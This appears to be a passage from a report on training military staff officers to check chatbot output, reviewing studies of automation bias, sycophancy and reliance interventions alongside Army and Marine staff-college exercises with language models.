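Checking against the source means comparing a claim with something the chatbot did not write, such as the division's order, a map or a planning table. Pilots do something similar on every flight. Ong and colleagues describe how crews record altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and compare them with a plan calculated before take-off. The habit carries over to staff work that has a source to check against, but most predictions about the enemy have none.

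Having a colleague check the output carries over from certified automation to language models if she has her own evidence. Airline pilots can cross-check each other because each has separate instruments, but two officers reading the same chatbot answer share a single source. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. A second reader should therefore start from the order instead of the draft.

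Staff officers can also follow the pilots' rule of reducing automation when it does something unexpected. They can give the chatbot a smaller part of the work, do the calculations in a spreadsheet, or stop using the chatbot.

It is hard to know when to step down to less automation. A pilot can see the nose rising when it should be falling, but a bad paragraph can look like a good one. Pilots are also supposed to understand the function of their automation at all times, and no officer can meet that standard with a language model. The rule could be adapted to cover the output instead, so that an officer who can't explain to the commander where a number came from steps down until he can.

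### A fuel estimate from a chatbot

Suppose an order sends 40 trucks to deliver ammunition 180 kilometres away. The trucks will idle for four hours while soldiers unload them and, according to a later paragraph of the order, return the same night. Each truck burns a gallon every five kilometres on the road and a gallon an hour while idling. The drive out takes 1,440 gallons, the wait 160 and the drive back 1,440, for a total of 3,040.

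An officer uploads the order and asks a chatbot to estimate the fuel needed. The chatbot answers 1,600 gallons and neatly shows its working for the drive out and the wait. Every number is correct, but the estimate leaves out the return journey.

If the officer has worked out a few convoys by hand this year, 1,600 may look low to him before he checks anything. An officer who has only ever used the chatbot doesn't have this benefit of unaided practice.

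If he works out his own answer first, he multiplies 40 trucks by 360 kilometres, divides by five and gets 2,880. This takes two minutes, and when he sees that the chatbot's figure is much lower, he rechecks the order. The method fails if he, like the chatbot, overlooks the return journey. He would then get 1,440, see that the chatbot's figure was close, and feel more confident than he should.

The chatbot's estimate leaves out the return journey. To find the omission, he has to list each movement in the order and look for it in the estimate. Checking the chatbot's claims against their sources would not reveal it, because the order does say 40 trucks, the map does show 180 kilometres, and the planning table does give those consumption rates.

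The same applies to a colleague. If the officer gives a sergeant the estimate and asks her to look it over, she will probably tick the same lines. If the officer gives her only the order and asks which vehicles go where, she will list two journeys.

Stepping down would work here too. If the officer doesn't understand why the total is so low, they could ask the chatbot for a table of movements without totals. The table would show only one journey, which is easier to notice than a missing term in a paragraph of arithmetic. The officer could step down further to a spreadsheet or a pencil.

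An instructor could use this estimate in a drill, giving it to 20 officers along with several correct ones and counting how many send it on. The following week, she could then give them an estimate that includes both journeys but uses the wrong consumption rate, to find out whether they learned to check estimates or only to look for a missing return journey.

### When checking costs as much as doing the work

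A chatbot saves time only if getting and checking its answer takes less time than doing the work. Suppose a fuel estimate takes 30 minutes by hand. Getting the chatbot's estimate takes 5 minutes and checking it against the order takes 10, so the officer saves 15 minutes and can still justify the estimate.

A chatbot saves a staff little time on a course of action if they check it fully. Suppose the staff needs four hours to develop one by hand, and a chatbot drafts one in ten minutes. The staff can check the distances and supplies in perhaps an hour. But to judge whether the plan suits this enemy and this ground, and whether a better one exists, they have to study the ground, think through what the enemy might do and sketch alternatives, which is the same work that took four hours by hand. Developing their own plan before reading the chatbot's would also take four hours. A staff that reports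 saving a lot of time on courses of action has probably skipped some of the checking.

Checking also takes more time per error found when errors are rare. If one estimate in 100 contains a serious error and each check takes 10 minutes, the staff needs almost 17 hours of checking to find each error. That is worthwhile if the error would strand 40 trucks, but not if it would misplace a name on a seating plan. A headquarters can decide beforehand which products always get the full check, so that a tired officer doesn't have to decide late at night.

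Some uses need almost no checking. The brigade at Fort Polk, for example, had its tool generate awkward questions. Staff can dismiss a silly question in a few seconds, and a good one can expose a flaw that they then confirm for themselves, so they never have to rely on the tool being right.

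## What happened when users of language models were trained?

The students in the Berlin experiments used an aid that could fail in only a few ways. Researchers have since studied people who take advice from language models, including some who had taken a course first. The largest trials of trained users did not compare them with similar people who had no training, so we can't tell from these trials whether the training worked.

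### Doctors in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), and his colleagues ran two randomised trials with doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output. According to LUMS, the doctors also learned to recognise when the AI is wrong.

One trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested whether access to a model improves the diagnostic reasoning of doctors trained to use one. Sixty doctors took part and 58 finished. Each had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4o and ordinary reference sources, and the other half could use only the reference sources. Experts graded the possible diagnoses each doctor listed, the evidence for and against them,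 and the proposed next steps.

Doctors with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for doctors without it. After adjustment, the gap was 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case. GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they did not use some of its good advice. But the doctors did better than the model on 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed.

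The trial can't support Qazi and colleagues' conclusion that the result underscores the need for AI education, because the doctors without GPT-4o had taken the same course. The 27.5-point difference is the effect of giving trained doctors GPT-4o, and we don't know how much the course helped.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier American trial in which half of 50 doctors had access to a language model but no comparable course. Those doctors scored 76% and the others 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points above the doctors who worked without it. The 20 hours of teaching may explain why the gain was 27 points in the later trial and only 2 in this one. But the American doctors scored 74% even without the model, which left them much less room to improve, and the two trials used different cases and models.

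In the other Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 doctors could consult GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and planted errors in three of the six for the other half. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

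Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' top choice was the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

These averages include the three unaltered cases. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors shown planted errors scored about 62% on the altered cases. They also put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the altered cases, so they were far from copying all of the model's output.

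The trial shows that a 20-hour course does not make doctors immune to wrong advice, but it doesn't show whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group. Trained doctors lost 14 points to the planted errors. If untrained doctors would have lost 28, the course halved the damage. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost 8, it did harm. The trial is equally consistent with all three. To tell which was true, Qazi's team would have needed four groups, trained and untrained, with and without planted errors.

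The two Pakistani trials also cannot supply each other's missing groups. Doctors in one trial scored about 62% on cases where GPT-4o's advice was wrong, while doctors without a model in the access trial scored 42.6%. Wrong advice is very unlikely to have improved diagnoses, so the trial with the wrong advice probably had easier cases or more able doctors.

A later trial also had no untrained group for comparison. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave advice from ChatGPT-5.1 to 72 doctors who had all taken a training course. The advice again contained errors in three of six cases. Showing accuracy ratings beside it raised the doctors' scores by 7.6 points.

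### Is a chatbot different from a mistaken colleague?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from a colleague has the same effect on a doctor as wrong information from a model. If they are right, the planted-error trial measured how doctors respond to bad advice in general, and little of the "automation bias" is specific to automation. Doctors might then benefit more from practice in handling second opinions from any source than from a course on how language models work.

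I think they are mostly right about a single case, but a headquarters wouldn't use a chatbot the way it uses a colleague. An officer knows which colleague is careless with numbers, and a colleague will often say when a question is outside her field. A chatbot answers every question in the same assured tone, and an officer may consult it forty times a day.

They also argue that the right response to advice depends on whether the user or the model is more accurate at the task, and on whether they make the same mistakes. Each question has two possible answers, which gives four zones. As an example of how much the zone matters, a user and a model might each judge 100 cases, with the better of the two getting 90 right and the other 80. If they make the same mistakes, the better one's 10 mistakes all fall among the other's 20.

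| More accurate | Where the mistakes fall | Most the pair could get right | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The same cases | 90 | Accept the model's answer, since the user's review can't improve it |
| Model | Different cases | 100 | Usually accept it, but look hard at the kinds of case the model gets wrong |
| User | The same cases | 90 | Keep one's own answer |
| User | Different cases | 100 | Answer first, then use the model to look for something missed |

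Placing a task in a zone requires the user's accuracy, the model's accuracy, and the number of cases that both got wrong. To get these figures, the user and the model must work through the same cases, and the correct answers must be known. The access trial in Pakistan supplied roughly this information. GPT-4o was more accurate overall, but the doctors did better on 31% of cases, which suggests that the task belongs in the second row of the table. It would be useful to teach those doctors to accept GPT-4o's diagnosis unless the case contains a warning sign or a piece of context that its answer doesn't address.

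A headquarters could find out which zone fuel estimates fall in by having officers and the chatbot work through 100 past convoys, but it doesn't have the records to do the same for courses of action. A supplier's update could also move a task from one zone to another.

Deferring to automation is sometimes the right choice, although courses on automation bias assume it is a mistake. According to an essay covered in Medical Economics, doctors often distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. This tendency appeared in about 75% of studies on the subject and was strongest among highly trained experts. The magazine also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. A course that made such doctors more suspicious of AI would probably make them do worse.

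### Reading about errors and practising with them

Some experiments did include people who had no lesson. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave a random selection of final-year school pupils a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the pupils then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong ones 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce these commission errors, and the pupils who had read it rejected more of the correct recommendations, a shift towards algorithm aversion.

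A workshop in a French school went better. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, compared 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. Part of the workshop explained how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. For the rest, small groups received a goal and a ready-made prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and rewrote the prompt if necessary.

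Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the researchers had left important information out of half the prompts without telling the pupils.

Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final answers averaged 11.38 out of 20, and the other pupils' answers averaged 10.29. The workshop clearly changed how pupils asked for help, but it improved their finished work only slightly.

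The difference may not all be due to the workshop. The school assigned whole classes to the groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed in ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were weaker, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was.

The two school studies fit the pattern from Berlin, where experiencing failures protected students better than a warning did. But the studies measured different skills, so they don't establish that practice works and reading doesn't. Puppart and Aru tested whether pupils could reject a wrong answer, while Clerc and colleagues tested whether pupils could spot an incomplete question and ask again. Clerc and colleagues' workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources.

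Staff officers need to write complete prompts and to recognize wrong answers. An officer might ask a chatbot how much fuel 40 trucks need to reach a village and forget to include the return trip. The workshop might have helped him notice the omission, but it would have been less useful if his prompt had been complete and the answer had been wrong but stated confidently.

### When the chatbot borrows the user's mistake

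Unlike autopilots, language models also tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested a lesson meant to counter this tendency on 60 adults with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their importance for surviving an imaginary emergency, discussed the problem with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before the lesson and twice after it.

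People's first rankings contained an average of 2.2 wrong items, meaning items the experts had not chosen. For each additional wrong item in a person's ranking, GPT-4o's advice contained about 0.25 more wrong items on average, so people who started with worse answers got worse help.

All participants watched a short video that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 learned general tips for writing clear prompts, and 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence. After the second lesson, GPT-4o was much less likely to put a person's wrong item at the same place in the list. But it repeated the wrong items about as often as before, and the second group's final rankings were no more accurate than the first group's.

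This complicates the advice to form one's own answer first. If an officer pastes his list of constraints into the chat and asks whether it looks right, the chatbot may repeat it back with praise. He should keep his answer out of the chat until the chatbot has given its own, although Koyuturk and colleagues did not test that rule separately.

### Changing the advice instead of the user

Two experiments changed what users saw instead of training them. The results are useful to instructors because they show which cues help people tell good advice from bad.

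Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 Americans online. Each answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of beans in two photographed jars. After answering alone, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The advice on the logic questions was right about half the time. Some people saw the advice unchanged. For others, the researchers added a reminder to verify it, coloured the words the model was less sure of, or gave the reasoning without the answer.

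The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Change to the advice | Switched to it when it was right | Switched to it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words coloured | 52% | 38% |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 37% |

People who saw plain advice could barely tell right advice from wrong. Colouring the words and hiding the answer made people follow less wrong advice. They also followed less right advice, although those drops were small enough to be chance. People became more cautious, but not clearly better at judging the advice. Only the reminder led people to follow more right advice and less wrong advice.

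That is a surprisingly good result for a single sentence, and it gives some support to GenAI.mil's reminder to double-check everything. I wouldn't base a policy on it, though, because the reminder in the study didn't improve people's judgement on the bean jars, and the result for the logic questions was only just statistically significant, in a study that ran many tests. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a message that appears every time.

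None of the changes significantly improved the answers. People got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% with GPT-4o's advice. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, they would have got 62%. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied the explanations and links that chatbots attach to their answers. They gave 308 Americans eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer the researchers prepared using ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity, a search tool running GPT-4o. Half the answers were wrong.

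Adding an explanation made people agree more with both right answers (from 67% to 78%) and wrong ones (from 78% to 83%). Adding links to sources instead raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%, so sources did improve judgement.

But 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source. When the model's answer was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Even so, they got almost two-thirds of these questions wrong, although the linked sources contained the evidence.

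People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself: 70% agreed, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. For example, the answer about Brazil was yes, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million and 430 million, a ratio of roughly half. An instructor can teach officers to check for contradictions, for example by adding up the legs of a journey and comparing the sum with the stated total. This method has limits, because only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction.

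Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT-4o freely. Its first answer was wrong in 13 tasks, and people accepted it in 9 of them. The researchers then showed them a list of sample questions for challenging the chatbot, such as why its answer might be wrong, and had them repeat the tasks. Participants gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 repeats, so the list evidently did little to help them question the chatbot.

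### Feeling skilled

Instructors often end a course by asking trainees how confident they feel, but research suggests that the answers are a poor measure of how well trainees perform. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa et al., 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 LSAT logic questions. They got about 3 more right than people normally do, but overestimated their own scores by about 4. A second experiment with 452 people had similar results.

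People who knew more about AI were more overconfident, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account from the Finnish research institute HIIT. The researchers offered extra pay for accurate self-assessment, so people had a reason to be honest. Most entered only one prompt per question, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

Nobody in the Aalto study took a course, so it doesn't show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident. People who already overrate themselves may also overrate their knowledge of AI. The French pupils' ratings of how well they understood and used AI were unrelated to their scores. A commander who picks the section's keenest chatbot user to check everybody's output may therefore pick the person least likely to doubt it.

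Medical students had similar trouble judging the AI's influence on them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on AI's limits and then a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Sixty-five improved and 26 got worse. Both groups felt more influenced by the AI than students whose performance did not change, so students could not tell from feeling influenced whether the AI had helped them. The lecture's effect is unknown because the study had no group that went without it.

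### What stronger models change

Most of these experiments used GPT-4o or a smaller related model. Current models are much stronger and would make fewer mistakes on the same questions, so any result that depends on how often a model is wrong is out of date. For example, a current model would probably outperform the Pakistani doctors by more than GPT-4o did.

How people respond to a wrong answer may have changed much less. Qazi, Bo and Kim's teams chose which answers would be wrong, so their results show how readers respond to a fluent mistake, whichever model might have made it. More recent work suggests the same. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 experiment that deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on the questions. People got 27% right without the model and 9% with it. Paying them for correct answers raised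 their score with the model only to 16%.

In the planted-error trial and in the experiments by Bo, Kim, and Puppart and Aru, about half of the advice was wrong for participants who received any bad advice. That gives researchers plenty of errors to study, but it exaggerates the value of caution. For example, suppose a person and a model disagree 100 times. If the model is wrong in 50 of them, colouring words as in Bo's experiment prevents about 9 switches to a wrong answer and about 7 to a right one. If the model is wrong in only 5, the colouring prevents about 1 switch to a wrong answer and 13 to a right one. It would then be worth using only if acting on a wrong answer did about fifteen times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true for an ammunition convoy, but not for most things a staff writes.

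Teaching people to be suspicious of models in general therefore becomes a worse idea as models improve. It was already a poor idea, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, an account by the German research centre TRR 318 of two image-classification experiments. Urging people to be sceptical of the AI's advice did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

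A lesson that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones is useful whatever the model's error rate, because it doesn't lead them to reject good advice. Of the lessons in these experiments, clicking through to a source and looking for contradictions seem the most likely to do this. Both work only when the answer contains something to check, so neither would have helped an officer whose chatbot had left out the return journey.

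## What is known about how soldiers and staff officers respond to training?

Very little of the evidence on reliance training comes from soldiers. In one experiment, researchers measured how often participants followed wrong advice from a machine, but they tested only cadets using a simulated machine. Instructors and students at two staff colleges have described planning exercises with language models, but none of them counted how often officers were right to accept what the model wrote.

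### Ten aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared how cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and civilians did on a test of identifying aircraft as friendly or enemy. The cadets took the test in May 2025, after the director of a compulsory course emailed 529 of them, and 236 finished it for a little extra credit. The civilians were the 702 people in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

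Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then five easier and five harder rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. After each first answer, participants usually saw the opinion of an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could keep or change their answer.

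The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and they varied the description of the adviser. Some messages said the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", and others said it was still being tested and trained.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
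| Rejected correct AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets' commission error rate was 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These rates seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The researchers estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

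Because the rates of rejecting correct advice were similar, Kahn and colleagues suggested that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. But these rates probably don't measure algorithm aversion well. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so a rejection rate of 44.4% would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct suggestions. Cadets who got 77% of the practice rounds right would usually have given the correct answer before seeing the AI's. The count therefore seems to include many cadets who already agreed with the AI and had no answer to change.

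It is also hard to tell calibration from caution in this experiment. An adviser that is right half the time on a question with two answers is no better than chance, so anyone who could see the aircraft clearly did best to ignore it. Cadets changed fewer answers than the civilians did, whether the advice came from an AI or a human. They may just have trusted their own eyes, and they had better reason to than the civilians, who scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would produce.

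### What the cadets responded to

The best evidence of calibration is the cadets' response to the description of the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the civilians. An instructor would want a pilot to respond to the crosswind limit in the flight manual as the cadets did to the description.

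But in the experiment, the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong as often as the one described as still in testing, because the researchers had set the accuracy of both at random. The cadets had no reason to suspect this, so their response was sensible. It would protect them in the field only if they were told the truth about the machine.

Nobody can truthfully make such a claim about a chatbot for open-ended staff work, because there is no single task to test it on. As of mid-2026, the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or accuracy measures for GenAI.mil, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. An official at Anthropic, which makes Claude, said the company's chief worry was that it had not validated its model for compiling target lists, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer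 robots*.

Officers who look for a claim that the chatbot was tested and find none might reject much of its good advice, or they might accept some other claim instead. In its launch announcement, the Pentagon called the portal's tools certified and "secure for operational use", and said that a link to Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable". The certification covers data protection, but a lieutenant used to certified radios and vehicles could easily assume it covers the answers too.

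Kahn and colleagues didn't include an adviser without any description, so their results don't show which of these an officer would do.

### How far the West Point result carries

Defense One reported on a study of West Point cadets in a 2026 article headlined *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. The advice in the study was a sentence written by the researchers, with no chatbot involved, although the article described cadets as less likely to trust "a mistaken chatbot". The sentence gave one of two possible answers, and a cadet could check it against three visible features of an aircraft. A staff officer may have to check several pages without a picture.

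The experiment doesn't show that training caused the difference either, because the researchers did not assign anyone to West Point at random. Of the cadets, 72% were men and 59% were studying science or engineering, compared with 43% and 36% of the civilians. The cadets also took the test three years after the civilians, when ChatGPT had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. Even if so, people who have used chatbots for two years may have learned from experience that a confident answer can be wrong.

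The cadets knew more about AI, which West Point teaches to all of them. But in the researchers' statistical model, knowledge of AI, practice scores and attitudes to AI didn't predict who would follow wrong advice once the model accounted for whether someone was a cadet. Being a cadet in 2025 was associated with fewer errors, which could be due to military training, selection for the academy, greater effort on the test or the later date.

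The design also left out omission errors. When participants received no advice, they moved on to the next aircraft without a chance to reconsider, so the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had come to depend on a warning.

Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test with sergeants, officers from other services and mid-career personnel, the groups that fill most headquarters.

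### Planning exercises with a language model

The US Army Command and General Staff College teaches officers who are about to take senior staff jobs. On 12 November 2025, 32 of its students used a language model to judge the outcome of each move in a war game set in the Pacific. They had received two hours of instruction on using AI, writing prompts and overriding the model, according to *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026).

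Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, by instructors and students who took part, reports that the student officers caught many problems. They corrected optimistic estimates of losses, raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the enemy's missile salvoes, and restated the scenario when a conversation grew too long for the model. The model also identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the logistics team had missed.

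The officers checked the model's results against tables of missile hit probabilities in the system. This let them catch figures the model had misapplied, but not errors in the tables themselves. The tables probably helped the officers more than two hours of teaching did, although the exercise can't separate the two effects.

The participants recorded speed and volume, but nobody recorded how many of the model's errors the officers missed. The two groups with AI completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed no more than two, and the groups with AI identified 40% more risks and possible developments. Each turn produced 800 to 1,200 words, and the officers then met for 60 to 90 seconds to validate the text. Reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes, so unless the officers had read the text beforehand, they could have checked only part of it.

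One student, Captain Regina Ebell, told Hauck that AI is "not a magic box that you turn loose and trust blindly". An instructor would hope for this attitude, but her remark is about trust and doesn't show how she used the system. Ebell had also helped build the system and knew more about its weaknesses than most of the players.

Another exercise at the college shows how hard it is to judge reliance without a known right answer. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, by the instructor Thad Weist and two students, describes a turn in which three friendly companies attacked more than five enemy companies to hold them in place. In the model's result, the friendly force kept 75% of its combat power and the enemy kept 40%. The staff thought this was too good to be true and asked for the reasoning. The model's explanation was that it had counted the full effect of the available aircraft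 and artillery.

The staff then ran the turn again with weaker support:

| Aircraft | Artillery | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Fully effective | Fully effective | 75% |
| Fully effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Fully effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

Weist and the students concluded that the model's first answer was sound and that the staff had assumed, without noticing, that the support would achieve little. The conclusion about the staff's assumption is convincing, but the reruns don't establish that the first answer was sound. They show only that the model gave worse results for weaker support, which it would do even if every figure were 20 points too high. To test the 75% figure, the staff would have needed a calculation from doctrine tables or a result from a real battle. They may have been right to accept the answer, or they may have given up a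 correct doubt because the model's explanation was good.

There was some reason for doubt, because in the same exercise detailed prompts that listed every friendly action had repeatedly skewed results towards the friendly side, and the staff had to step in. Shorter prompts gave more realistic outcomes, but the staff again judged what was realistic.

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) uses student surveys and the vendor's usage records to describe how a small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model in four planning exercises in 2024–25. Students used the model most in mission analysis and less in the later steps, when they preferred to ask each other. They were also more eager to use it outside their own field. An artillery officer playing a logistics planner consulted it readily because he expected it to cover the basics of a subject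 he didn't know.

Students relied on the model most where they knew least. This is sensible in one respect, since a novice gains more from a good basic answer than an expert does, but it also means they relied on the model most where they were least able to notice an error. The logistics officer who could have spotted a missing return journey found the model's answers redundant and stopped asking. Chapa and Cantu recommend having planners compare their own analysis with the model's at every step, which would get experts checking the model's answers again. If planners finish their own analysis first, this would also be a form of answering before looking at the model's output.

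### When the model plays headquarters

In a later two-week exercise at the Army college, 61 students played a division and the model played the corps, the headquarters above it. The instructors' only officer for the corps role was a medical officer with little targeting experience. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), also by Weist, reports that the model supplied enemy updates, damage assessments and new problems for the students to solve. Intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, up from rarely more than three in earlier years.

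This use needs less accuracy than real planning does, because an enemy rocket battery that the model invents simply becomes part of the exercise. But the students then spend two weeks treating a language model's text as fact, with no reason to question it and no source to check it against, which could teach the opposite of what a reliance drill teaches. An instructor could reduce the risk by telling students that some of the corps reports will be wrong, as some real reports are, and by planting a few contradictions for them to find.

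Weist lists automation bias among the risks and warns of "voluminous but shallow" products, but did not measure either. Twenty pages take about seven times as long to read as three, so a staff with the same hour for reading will skim the longer document.

### What the services teach now

People who spoke to DefenseScoop for *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) said that when GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, the Pentagon had banned uploading personal data but had provided no comprehensive guide or formal training. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force said he would not use the portal until somebody told him which jobs it was for. A defence official complained that the Google model drew on stored web pages unless the user switched this off, and that nobody had taught users about the setting. The official called the feature "catastrophic for accuracy", although the department had presented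 the link to Google as a safeguard.

The department offers free training, which the launch announcement described as "designed to build confidence in using AI". By June 2026, 50,000 people had signed up, one for every 30 users, and others were on a waiting list, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Confidence is an odd aim for a course about a tool whose answers often sound more certain than they should. More confidence would help the Air Force leader who won't log in, but it might harm a planner who already copies the tool's answers.

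The Marine Corps has gone further and made a course compulsory. FedScoop's *The Marine Corps mandates 'Basic AI' training course for all troops* reports that all active-duty Marines and reservists must finish it by the end of 2026. The one-time course takes about 45 minutes and covers key concepts and uses, such as how AI can support decisions. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates basic AI training course for all troops* (2026) reports that the Corps says the course "emphasizes awareness rather than technical expertise" and plans intermediate and advanced courses.

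The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of teaching, but planted errors still lowered their scores by 14 points. There is little reason to expect 45 minutes of awareness training to work better.

Some bases run their own sessions. A workshop at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma on prompts, AI agents and how models behave drew more people than its rooms could hold, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*.

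The Department of Defense may soon have a department-wide minimum requirement for AI training. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, December 2026) reported that the department was creating "very basic" but compulsory training, citing Rebecca Morgan, who directs the academy of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Congress had already asked, in a law for 2020, for a curriculum to give service members a basic knowledge of AI, and the department responded with its *DoD AI Education Strategy* (2020).

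A security academy may well emphasise security, as Congress did when it last changed the training rules. A law enacted on 18 December 2025 gave the Pentagon a year to add AI to its compulsory cybersecurity training, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025). The new content must cover the "unique cybersecurity challenges" of AI, according to the provision as quoted by CyberScoop. An officer who has mastered it will know not to paste a secret order into an unclassified chatbot, but may still pass on a chatbot's fuel estimate that leaves out the return journey.

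The department also has few people to find out whether any of this works. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) does mention measurement in its guide, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, but as a question for each organisation to ask itself.

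### The Political Declaration

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of legally non-binding principles that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under one provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The stated aims are to help them judge soundly when to use the systems and to reduce automation bias.

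The provision covers commanders as well as operators, which matters in staff work because the person who signs a plan may never have seen the chatbot's draft.

The provision fits certified machines better than chatbots, because it assumes that someone knows the system's capabilities and limitations and can teach them. It mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a course that made officers reject everything would satisfy that part of it. It also doesn't define sufficient training, so a government could claim that a 45-minute course complies.

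### Broader AI education

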